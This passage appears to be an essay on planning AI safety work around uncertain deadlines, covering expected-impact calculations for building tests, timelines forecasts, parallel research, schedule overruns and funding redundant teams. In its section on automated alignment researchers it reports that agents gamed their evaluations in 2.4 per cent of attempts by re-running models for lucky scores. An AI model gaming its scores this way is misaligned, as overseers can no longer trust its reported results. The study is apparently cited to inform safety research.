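An early warning can undo most of the damage. If the team always discovers by month 2 whether it will be late, and the others restart as soon as they are told, the chance of having tests in time rises from 70 to 78.5 per cent, and the team's impact rises from 30.7 to 39.2. In practice, the others' engineers may have moved to other projects by then. The team would do better to announce its chance of success along with the project, so that the others can decide whether 70 per cent is good enough.

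### When AI systems could do the work

By 2026, the "someone else" who might do a piece of safety research could be an AI system. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which came out of an Anthropic research programme, describes agents that try to fix faults in other models. The agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, propose a training method, try it on a small model for about half an hour and use the score to choose what to try next. Five of them work in parallel on one fault for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues chose ten faults, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

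The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the people. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150 an hour.

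Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people never saw how their submitted ideas scored, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The automated result is also the best of about 150 attempts with noisy scores, compared with roughly four human ideas per fault. Researchers at the leading companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. The experiment does show that an automated search can find good methods quickly and cheaply once people have built a reliable way to score them.

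This matters for the team in our example because its project is to build tests. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks and that agents then search for methods. Without a benchmark, the agents have no way to measure improvement. So the agents could soon replace someone fixing a well-measured fault, but they would make new tests more valuable. This division of labour may not last. Chen and colleagues did not try to automate building benchmarks, so their results don't show how well agents would do it.

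The pace of this research makes past finishing times an unreliable guide. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that repairs safety failures with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that agents outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The two papers used different tasks, so they don't measure a trend, and both come from Anthropic's own programmes. But rival researchers can use such agents too, and a group that needed a year for its last set of tests may need much less for the next.

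This supports an argument for waiting. If AI will soon do a piece of work in two days for a few hundred dollars, a team that spends five months on it now only gets the result sooner. Wen and colleagues describe human researchers as the bottleneck because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. On this view, people should choose work that AI can't yet do.

However, "soon" may be after the deadline. The 48-hour run is only part of the time needed. Before it, the systems have to become good enough, and someone with access to the model has to give them the task. Afterwards, someone has to check the results, since Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly agents re-running the same model to get a better score by chance. Some tests will also take a long time however clever the researcher is, because certain faults may appear only when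 a model has been working for days.

Whether the team should wait for AI to produce the tests depends on how likely AI is to meet the deadline and what else the team could do. With an on-time probability of 0.7 and other groups carrying on as before, building the tests has an impact of 42.5. If there is also a separate chance q that AI systems produce usable tests by month 6, the impact falls to 42.5 × (1 − q). Building the tests delays the team's less urgent idea by five months, which reduces impact by 10, so building them is still better unless q is above about 76 per cent. The team needs five months and has six, so it can wait a month to learn more. If it waits longer, it is relying on AI and the other groups to meet the deadline.

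AI might also carry out the less urgent idea later. If so, delaying it loses less than 10, and the case for starting with the tests is stronger.

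## Deadlines that are uncertain or move

Companies rarely say months ahead when they will release a model, and announced dates can move. In 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October, and the EU postponed some duties under its AI law. A team that doesn't know the date can estimate its project's impact for each possible date and take the average, weighted by how likely each date is.

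### Averaging over the possible dates

Suppose the release is equally likely to come in month 3, 6, 12 or 24. As before, the team finishes in month 5, the others take 12 months on average, and tests that arrive in time are worth 100.

| Release date | Chance that the others miss it | Team's impact if this is the date | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 77.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Month 6 | 60.7% | 60.7 | 15.2 |
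| Month 12 | 36.8% | 36.8 | 9.2 |
| Month 24 | 13.5% | 13.5 | 3.4 |

The team's total impact is 27.7, allowing for rounding. More than half comes from month 6, although it is only one of four equally likely dates. Later dates contribute less because the others have longer to catch up, and month 3 contributes nothing because the team isn't ready. The dates soon after a team can finish therefore matter most to it.

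Planning around one typical release date gives the wrong estimate of impact. The average release date here is 11.25 months, which would give the team an impact of 39.2. This estimate is too high because it ignores the one in four chance that the company releases the model before the tests are ready.

Uncertainty also makes speed more valuable. If the team knew that the release would come in month 6, it would gain nothing by finishing in month 3 instead of month 5. With four possible dates, finishing in time for month 3 raises its impact from 27.7 to 47.2. A more thorough set of tests that took ten months would miss both early dates and, if it were no more useful, have an impact of only 12.6. It would have to be more than twice as useful to make up for the delay.

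The team should repeat the calculation when it learns something new. If month 3 passes without a release, the average impact over the three remaining dates is 37. If the company then announces a postponement to month 24, the impact falls to 13.5. But the team now needs only two more months to finish, so it can put the tests aside and return to them if the others are still behind a year later. A postponement can raise the impact of a team that would have been late. A team that needs eight months has no impact on a release in month 6, but an impact of 36.8 if the company moves the release to month 12.

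### Preparing for risks that might come early

The same pattern can appear when the uncertain date is the arrival of very capable AI. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that, all else being equal, people should work earlier and focus on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when we will have to face each risk, extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks in future. Only people working now can prepare for a risk that comes soon, so each of them makes up a larger share of the effort than they would for a later risk, which many more people will have a chance to prepare for.

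His model compares safety work for two cases, one where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015 and one where it arrives 20 to 70 years after. The value of a little extra work on either case is the probability of that case, p, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves the problem.

To estimate that chance, Cotton-Barratt assumed that we have very little idea how hard the problem is. It might take ten years of one person's work, or ten thousand. Going from 10 person-years to 20 is then about as likely to be enough as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work. One more person-year adds a chance proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do before they need the solution. He also included a factor n for how relevant today's work will turn out to be, since it is easier to see what would help if AI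 comes soon. This gives:

```
value of work for "soon"     p(soon)     n(soon)     r(later)
------------------------  =  -------  ×  -------  ×  --------
value of work for "later"    p(later)    n(later)    r(soon)
```

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They thought an early arrival was about a fifth as likely as a late one, but that present work would be one and a half times as relevant to it, and that a late arrival would leave time for ten times as much work. The product of the medians is 3.3, so by these estimates work for an early arrival is about three times as valuable as work for a late one.

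The model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model takes the opposite extreme, in which work on each problem grows exponentially, so anyone who raises the total by 1 per cent now keeps it 1 per cent higher for good. The benefit of that boost is the same whenever AI arrives, but the boost is easier to achieve on the problem that has had less work so far. The median estimate was that the later problem had already received three times as much work. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66, so work for an early arrival is about two-thirds as valuable as work for a late one.

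Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates makes work for an early arrival about an eighth as valuable as work for a late one, while combining the highest makes it about 150 times as valuable. The results could also change if returns do not diminish logarithmically. He concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people might be doing too little for an early arrival. A field that followed his advice would run separate projects for early and late arrivals, and would judge most of the late-arrival projects by how much further work they attract.

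### Which kinds of work can wait

Cotton-Barratt was adding to Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project about when different kinds of work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) do the most good. Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, which means that it is harder to tell what to work on when a threat is further away. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

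Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction does more good the sooner it happens. The same is true of self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better, because there is more time to use the result. Ord suggested that an hour spent recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of work later. But growth slows once a movement has reached the people most likely to join, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

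Ord also considered serial depth, the length of the chain of steps that people must do one after another. However many builders work on a skyscraper, they can't start the tenth floor before the ninth. Research that needs many such steps has to start early. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others, since the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

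His advice was to spend the following decade mostly on setting the course, improving skills and growing, and to leave most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was credible or attracted academics to the field. He relied partly on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. As of 2026, his own median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, only 12 years away. The two milestones differ, but by his earlier reasoning much of the time for building up has passed and direct research should take a larger share of the effort. Nearsightedness is a small problem for tests meant for a release expected within two years, because the team already knows the company and the capability.

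Cotton-Barratt's uncertainty about dates is a reason to do some of that direct research sooner than nearsightedness alone would suggest, but there is still a case for growth. One reader of Ord's essay, looking back in 2026, thought the effective altruist movement had repeatedly pulled people and money out of good ways of growing and was now short of the talent and influence needed for big problems.

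### The case for planning for later dates

People in AI safety use "timelines" to mean how long AI will take to reach some milestone, and many argue for acting as if timelines were short. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions this. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage is how much good a given strategy would do if a scenario happened, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

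MacAskill and Taylor accept that an early date would probably be more dangerous and that fewer people are preparing for it. But later dates allow more time to understand the problem and to build up money and staff. The effective altruist community has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If it kept growing at that pace from 2027 to 2035, it would be two to six times as large.

They also estimate how valuable the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. They put that value 30 to 50 per cent higher if the automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition makes it easier for a handful of people to take power. They put it 55 to 90 per cent higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, when they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage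 point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to help by the earlier date, and should focus on it. They think funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, such as making coups harder, should tentatively plan for dates around 2045. Humans are more likely to stay in control if the date is that late, so these improvements are more likely to matter.

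The numbers are weak, as MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge. On a different day, they could easily have ranked the future after an early transition highest. Forethought's more lasting point is that success may be worth different amounts at different dates, whereas the calculation for the tests uses V = 100 throughout. If later models were more dangerous, tests for a release in month 24 might be worth more than tests for one in month 6, but they would have to be worth about four and a half times as much for month 24 to contribute as much to the team's impact as month 6.

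In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord objects to planning around any single date. He defines "transformative AI" as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80 per cent interval for its arrival runs from 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, has a wide range. His most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything is 2028, but he puts only a 27 per cent chance on it arriving by then, and his 80 per cent interval extends beyond 2050.

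With a range this wide, slow projects lose less value than people often assume. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now believes he gave that argument too much weight. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it would still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI.

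The 80 per cent accounts only for the risk of being too late. As Ord acknowledges, direct work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and this can matter more than the risk that a slow project misses its deadline. So the book may keep most of its value and still be worth less than something its author could do this year.

*Timelines to what*, in Coefficient Giving's newsletter Multiplier, gives an example of how much neglectedness can matter. Someone could take a policy job in 2027, or study for a master's degree until the end of 2028 and then be 40 per cent more effective until 2036. The example uses the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI, rather than a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. He puts 15 per cent of the decisions' importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029 to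 2032, 20 per cent in 2033 to 2036 and 40 per cent later. On these figures the degree comes out ahead, by 63 to 60, because the person would be 1.4 times as effective for 45 per cent of the total, while going straight to work covers 60 per cent at normal effectiveness.

The newsletter then gives work before 2029 three times the weight of work in 2029 to 2036, since fewer people are working on the problem now and it is easier to see what would help. This makes the degree clearly the worse choice. The weights come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and Multiplier warns that they could be totally wrong. But the degree is worse at any early-years weight above 1.2, so the figure of three doesn't have to be accurate.

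### Dividing the work between dates

Preparing for an early date first also leaves time to prepare for a later one if the early date passes. Suppose ten people think a deadline will come in either two years or four, with equal chances, and want to do the same amount of work for each. They should spend the first two years entirely on the earlier date and, if it passes without the event, the next two on the later one.

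Delaney makes a similar argument in *What timelines to act on*. Switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse, because if the event comes later than planned, there is still time to change course. The exception is work that people can't hurry at the end, such as building a community. Weighing these and other considerations, he suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30 per cent chance that the event will have happened. In the example with four release dates, this would be month 6, the date that contributes most to the team's impact.

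Delaney admits that a single percentile is very simplistic. In principle, people in a field should compare projects by their impact across all the dates, as the table does for the tests. He also expects people to specialise, even if they agree on the probabilities. Those already working at a leading AI company or in an important government post can do more about an early date, while a school pupil can do more about a late one.

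Ord would also change the mix of projects. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should prepare more for transformative AI coming soon, but suspects that people already working on AI risk are betting on an early date rather than hedging. They should take on more projects that need at least five years, such as starting research fields and training students. Projects meant for 2035 should also depend less on who runs the leading companies or the American government today, since both may have changed by then.

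Some slow projects may help even if the deadline arrives before they are finished. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that researchers can hand unfinished research to capable AI systems to continue. Without that starting point, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This strengthens the case for slow research when the deadline may be early, provided that the systems can do the research and someone gives them time to finish it.

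### When someone claims that a window is closing

A window is a limited period in which people can influence a decision, often with an unknown start and end. People who want money, votes or recruits often say that a window is closing, and they have a reason to say so whether or not it is true.

A team can respond sensibly without knowing whether a particular warning is true. By building the tests before working on its less urgent idea, the team loses only 10 units of value. If the tests are worth 60.7 units when a warning of a month 6 deadline is true and nothing when it is false, the team gains on average as long as at least one such warning in six is true and it can still return to the idea afterwards.

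A missed prediction is weak evidence that preparing was a mistake. Cotton-Barratt imagines a 1 per cent chance that AI comes soon. If it doesn't, in most cases the chance will look in hindsight as if it had been close to zero, and anyone who spent twenty years preparing will seem to have wasted them. He suspects that this fear of looking silly puts people off preparing for AI to come early, even when that work would be worthwhile.

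It helps to ask who will make the decision. A release has a deadline because particular managers at the company will approve it, and the team can find out what evidence those managers will consider and when they need it. A claim like "The next two years are critical for AI" doesn't give the team a date to work to, even if it is true. If nobody can say who will decide, or what they might do differently, the team has no reason yet to drop other work.

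The team should also find out what will be hard to reverse. For example, a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, but it can restrict a model that runs on its own computers. If a mistake would be fairly easy to correct, the deadline is soft and the team should count only the value that would be lost by waiting.

If the same people have announced a last chance before, it helps to check what happened next. Lawmakers may have taken up a similar bill the following year, or the company may have listened to the same advice after its release. Such a record makes the new warning less likely to be right, though some losses take years to become visible. A warning can also be early without being wrong. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that preparation should start at once because extremely advanced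 AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, a forecast that five years without such AI would not have disproved.

Many chances also recur, and a team that misses one release may be in time for the next. How much a miss matters depends on how long the wait is, whether others will be ready by then, and what damage happens in the meantime. Greenblatt estimates that 40 per cent of decision importance falls after 2036, which makes it hard to believe that any one moment is the last chance to influence AI. A given moment may still be the last chance for a particular team, for example if the only official who trusts it is about to leave.

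False urgency can also make later warnings less effective. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, was meant as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. Ord expects some people to dismiss its authors, or the wider community concerned about AI risk, if 2027 passes without incident, so he thinks it is dangerous to sum up a forecast in a single year. A team asking for help with its tests can give all four possible release dates and say they are equally likely. Its supporters will then know that month 6 was always more likely to pass without a release.

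## Speed, quality and the chance of finishing on time

Even if the company announced its release date, the team couldn't be sure of having its tests ready. A team's *on-time probability* is the chance that it delivers a usable result before the deadline. The earlier examples used 0.7. A real team has to estimate this chance, but it can raise that chance by spending more money or attempting less.

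### The date that matters

A result is useful only if it reaches decision-makers while they are still taking input. For a release in month 6, the managers may hold their last meeting two weeks earlier. If the tests reveal a fault just before that meeting, the engineers have no time to fix it, and the company has to delay the release or ship the fault. The team should plan backwards from the date the managers need the results.

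The plan should include every step between finishing the tests and using their results. Someone has to run the tests on the final version of the model, explain what the scores mean and get them onto the agenda. The team can save time by showing the managers an early draft, so that they understand the tests before the final scores arrive.

### Why adding people may not help

Serial depth limits how far extra people can speed up a project. For example, the team can't correct misleading questions until it has seen how the model answers them. Suppose steps like this take two of the five months, and more people could share the other three months of work. Doubling the team would then cut the total to 3.5 months, but a team of any size would still need at least two.

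New people also take time to become useful. In a 1975 book on managing software projects, Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. He had added programmers to a late operating system project that he managed at IBM. Newcomers have to learn what the others have already done, and the people who teach them have less time for their own work. Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", and whether new people delay a project depends on how much work is left.

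For example, suppose a team of four recruits four more people. Each newcomer spends the first month learning the job, which also takes up half of a colleague's time. If 12 person-months of work remain, the recruits cut the time to finish from 3 months to 2.25. If only 5 person-months remain, they increase it from 1.25 months to about 1.4. The team should therefore recruit at the start, before it knows whether it will be late.

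People disagree about how far this applies to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kidd (2023) argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that more of it should happen in parallel, partly because existing teams might not have time to do everything in sequence. He thought the main shortage was of research leads, who can choose a problem and direct others. Engineers and other contributors are easier to train or hire. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had shrunk partly because it couldn't find or train more research managers. Kidd concluded that existing organisations should stay small and that mentoring was the best way to produce new leads. He helps run the mentoring programme MATS, and his memo supports the argument with a few examples rather than data.

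In an earlier post, *A note about differential technological development*, Soares described why this approach might not work for some research. He imagined that it would take 1,000 person-years of work to ensure the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in every area). Researchers could split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them at the same time. The other 100 would consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If such AI were 26 years away, there would be just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years would make success impossible, even if doing so helped researchers complete the other 900 person-years.

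Soares made up these numbers to illustrate the point. He thinks many people can study the behaviour of existing models at once, but that theoretical work may need a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory. One reader objected that his examples were mathematical, and that engineering can go much faster with more people, as it has in wartime. Another replied that nobody yet understands alignment well enough to treat it as an engineering problem. A further objection was that parallel research may reveal which long theoretical projects are worth starting.

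Even AI researchers would face some of these limits. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more computing power allows more experiments at once but doesn't shorten an experiment whose steps depend on one another. A million AI researchers would also have to combine what they learned and avoid repeating each other's work. They should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off gain, but says hardly anyone has studied how large it would be. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing at what size extra agents stop helping.

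People or AI agents can share most of the work on tests for a model release once someone has a working first version. Soares's argument matters more for theory that must be ready before very capable AI arrives.

### Estimating how late a project will be

Peck and Scherer's *The weapons acquisition process* (1962) provides some evidence on overruns, drawn from detailed histories of twelve weapons programmes and seven commercial products. Programmes that fell further behind schedule also tended to go further over budget. Williamson, reviewing this research, reports a correlation of 0.57 between delays and cost overruns in weapons programmes, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

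American weapons programmes of the 1970s typically ran just over 10 per cent behind schedule and cost about 20 per cent more than planned, though they generally met their performance goals. Managers of military programmes have said that the main causes of disruption are changes to budgets or production rates, changes to requirements, and technical difficulties. The safety team's requirements change if the company alters the model or wants a different question answered. The project can then fall behind even if everyone works at the planned speed.

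A typical delay of just over 10 per cent would make a five-month project miss a meeting in month 5.5, but a weapons programme is a poor guide to how long tests take to build. The team would do better to list earlier sets of tests and divide the time each took by the time its builders had planned. Suppose it finds ten, which took 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.6 times as long as planned.

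To finish a five-month plan by month 6, the team can take at most 1.2 times as long as planned. Seven of the ten projects stayed within that limit, so the team's probability of finishing on time is about 0.7. If the managers need the results by month 5.5, the limit is 1.1 times, which only five projects met, and the probability falls to 0.5. The team's impact falls from 42.5 to 31.6, even though the others are also slightly more likely to miss the earlier date.

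The average project on the list took 1.34 times as long as planned, which would mean finishing in month 6.7. A team that looked only at the average would expect to miss the release, even though, based on the full list, it has a 70 per cent chance of making it. Ten projects can give only a rough estimate, and the list probably leaves out projects that people abandoned, which makes the estimate too optimistic. The team can adjust the estimate for a specific advantage, such as already having access to the model, but feeling confident isn't a good enough reason to change it.

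### Paying to finish sooner

Peck and Scherer described a trade-off between time and cost. As Scherer later summarised it, a project can save time in three ways. It can assign more skilled people, although each extra person helps less than the last. It can start a later step before an earlier one has produced all the useful information, at the risk of redoing some work. Or it can try several approaches at once, in case one fails. Each further month saved therefore tends to cost more than the one before, so a team has to judge how much finishing a month earlier is worth.

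When a deadline is hard and known in advance, shortening the plan helps only if the team might otherwise miss it. Plans overrun, so a shorter one leaves a useful margin. Based on the ten earlier projects, a four-month plan has an 80 per cent chance of meeting a deadline in month 6, compared with 70 per cent for a five-month plan. The higher chance adds about 6 units to the team's impact.

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, rejected the trade-off at an informal meeting in the early 1960s, insisting that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer thinks Schriever was emphasising the overhead effect, a term Scherer used with Peck. A project has to pay for managers and buildings every month, so a slow project can cost more than a faster one. Peck and Scherer's curve includes this effect at the slow end, where speeding up saves money, and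 their trade-off begins once a project is moving efficiently.

The correlation between delays and overspending doesn't prove Schriever's argument that hurrying saves money, because a technical problem can make a programme both late and expensive. For a safety team, his argument is strongest when people are on the payroll but waiting for something, such as access to the model, because getting it a month sooner saves both time and salaries.

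### Finishing a smaller version first

The weapons programmes of the 1970s generally kept their performance goals and let the schedule slip. A team with a hard deadline may need to keep the schedule and reduce its goals instead. Suppose it can produce a reduced version of the tests by month 2, covering only the most likely kinds of attack. This version is worth 60 if it arrives in time and the others' tests do not. The full version, ready in month 5, is worth 100 under the same conditions. The four possible release dates are again equally likely, and the others still take 12 months on average.

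| Release date | Impact of full version (month 5) | Impact of reduced version (month 2) | Impact of reduced version, then full version (month 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Month 6 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Month 12 | 36.8 | 22.1 | 36.8 |
| Month 24 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 13.5 |
| Average | 27.7 | 28.3 | 33.4 |

The reduced version is slightly better than the full one on average, but only because it is ready for a release in month 3. Small changes would reverse this. The full version is better if the reduced one is worth less than about 59, or if the chance of a release in month 3 is below 24 per cent and the other dates remain equally likely. If the team learns that the release won't come before month 6, the full version is better by 37 to 22.2.

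These figures hold only if both versions are ready exactly when planned. If both are as likely to overrun as the ten earlier projects, the full version's impact falls to 22.3, while the reduced version's falls only to 26. The reduced version loses less because its two-month plan leaves more time for delays before most of the possible dates.

The reduced version also lets the team start its less urgent idea three months sooner. That idea loses 2 units for every month of delay, so the earlier start saves 6 units, much more than the difference between the averages. If the team finishes whichever version it starts, the reduced version only has to be worth about 46 to be the better choice.

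Producing the reduced version first and then the full one has the highest impact in the table, but takes more time. The second stage adds 5 units of impact, but delaying the other idea loses an average of 7.5, even if the team stops as soon as the company releases the model. The team should continue to the second stage only if it has nothing as valuable as the other idea to do next, or if the first stage shows that the full version will be quicker to build than expected.

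### What haste does to quality

A team that hurries may also produce worse work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this among the structural biologists whose races they had studied before. The Protein Data Bank records objective measures of how well each protein structure fits the experimental data, so they could separate how careful the work was from how popular its topic was.

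In a sample of 20,434 structures, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each one, using only facts available before the project began, such as the type of protein and the species it came from. Structures ranked near the top by predicted citations were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom, and scientists finished them two and a half months sooner. Their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

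Adjusting for the size of the proteins, a rough guide to how hard they are to study, reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about a tenth, so the effect doesn't seem to be mainly because promising proteins are harder to study. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map a wide range of proteins. These groups publish papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, so they have less reason to race. The quality of their work also fell as proteins became more promising, but less steeply. Hill and Stein estimate from this difference that competition makes scientists finish the promising structures more than four months sooner and lowers their quality by at least 0.4 standard deviations.

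The mapping groups also finished over a year sooner on average, probably in part because they often release a structure without writing a paper. Their proteins tended to be simpler, so this isn't a direct comparison. Still, a safety team in a hurry should consider postponing its paper before it drops any checks.

Hill and Stein tested the effect of competition more directly in a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had preliminary results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on a similar project, and others that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and their scores on a list of planned checks were 3.4 per cent lower. For the most important checks, such as repeating the main experiment, the drop was 5 to 10 per cent. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers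 found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered.

The biologists said they would save a third of their time while dropping very few checks. They may not have wanted to admit to careless work, or they may have planned to work harder. Both studies are about races for credit, in which scientists never know how close their rivals are, so a team with a fixed deadline may respond differently.

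### When a flawed result is worth having

A flawed result that arrives in time can be better than a sound one that arrives too late. How good the result has to be depends on its use. Hill and Stein explain that a blurry protein structure may be enough to understand what the protein does, but designing a drug requires a sharper one. About 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories in their sample don't meet a suggested resolution limit for drug design. Similarly, rough tests may be enough to show that a model can break into networks, because one clear success proves it, but failing those tests is much weaker evidence that it can't.

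How much harm a rushed result does also depends on whether later work can build on it. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species. If he had rushed out a survey of half as many, someone could have added the rest without repeating his work. But improving a protein structure usually requires a new experiment. A scientist who stops after six months instead of a year may finish sooner, but the next one then needs a full year to reach the quality the first could have reached.

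Later scientists eventually restored about three-quarters of the quality lost to competition. Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A team can add to a set of test questions later, as with Sibley's survey. An experiment on whether a model helps beginners build a weapon is more like a protein structure, because if the team assigns people to the wrong groups, it may have to recruit new volunteers and start again.

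A rushed result can be worse than none if it gives false reassurance. If a fault would again do 1,000 units of harm, and the reduced tests have a 6 per cent chance of leading the company to fix it, they prevent 60 units of harm on average. Suppose the company then cancels an internal review because of a good score on these tests. If the review had a 5 per cent chance of catching the fault, the tests' net benefit falls to 10 units. If it had an 8 per cent chance, the tests add 20 units of harm on average. The team can reduce this danger by stating clearly which attacks it hasn't tested and asking the company to keep its other checks.

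A poor first version may also stay in use after something better appears. Suppose the company releases similar models in months 6, 12, 18 and 24, and keeps using whichever tests it receives first. The team delivers its reduced version in month 2. Over the four releases, the team gains an average of 80 units by supplying tests when the others have none ready, but loses 82 by keeping the others' full version from being used. If the company switched to the better tests as soon as they were ready, the team would keep the whole gain. The team could make this switch more likely by agreeing with the company in advance on a date to replace the reduced version.

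## Running several teams on the same problem as insurance

A team can raise only its own chance of finishing on time by hurrying or attempting less. A funder who needs the tests can also pay a second team to attempt them. This is *redundancy*, which means having more than one team attempt the same result in case one fails or is late. Redundancy looks like waste under the usual question of whether someone else would do the work anyway, because another team is already doing it.

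Suppose each team has on-time probability p, and one team's delays have nothing to do with another's. All n teams then miss the deadline with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

```
chance that at least one of n teams is on time = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If p is 0.5 and tests that arrive in time are again worth 100, the first team is worth 50. The second helps only if the first is late, so it adds 25. The third adds 12.5 and the fourth 6.25. If each team costs 10 in the same units, the funder should pay for three, which gives an 87.5 per cent chance of having the tests in time.

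The third grant will usually look like a mistake afterwards, because it makes a difference only if the first two teams are late and the third is on time, which happens one time in eight. A funder who judges each grant by whether it was needed will soon stop paying for third teams, even though they are worth more than they cost.

The right number of teams depends on how likely each one is to succeed.

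| On-time probability of each team | Value added by successive teams | Teams worth funding at 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10, 9, 8.1 | One at most |
| 0.3 | 30, 21, 14.7, 10.3, 7.2 | Four |
| 0.5 | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.3 | Three |
| 0.7 | 70, 21, 6.3 | Two |
| 0.9 | 90, 9 | One |

Redundancy is most useful for projects that are doubtful but not hopeless. A more valuable result justifies more teams, especially if each is unlikely to succeed. If the tests were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the funder should pay for six teams if each had a 0.5 chance of success, or 22 if each had a 0.1 chance. Scherer similarly finds that the best number of research projects rises with the value of success, and rises faster when each project is less likely to succeed.

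The value of adding a team also depends on the teams already working on the problem. In the running example, the company already has an 81.8 per cent chance of getting its tests by month 6. Another team as good as the first would raise this to 94.5 per cent, adding 12.7 units. If the new team had to put off a less urgent idea for five months, losing 10 units, joining would be only just worthwhile, and it would not be worthwhile if the same problem were likely to delay every team.

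### Trying designs at once or one after another

A funder could also wait to see how the first team does before paying for another. In 1961, Nelson used his invented fighter aircraft to compare some of the options. In Scherer's account of the example, building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The flight tests show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each prototype has a 40 per cent chance of being good. If the air force builds several, it develops a good one if there is one and a poor one otherwise.

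With a single prototype, the project costs an average of $90 million and takes an average of 58 months. Building two at once cuts these averages to $88 million and 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having a good design from 40 to 64 per cent, which saves an average of $12 million in development. A third prototype saves only $7.2 million, so it raises the total cost, but it cuts the average time by more than four months. If a month's delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, three prototypes is the best number.

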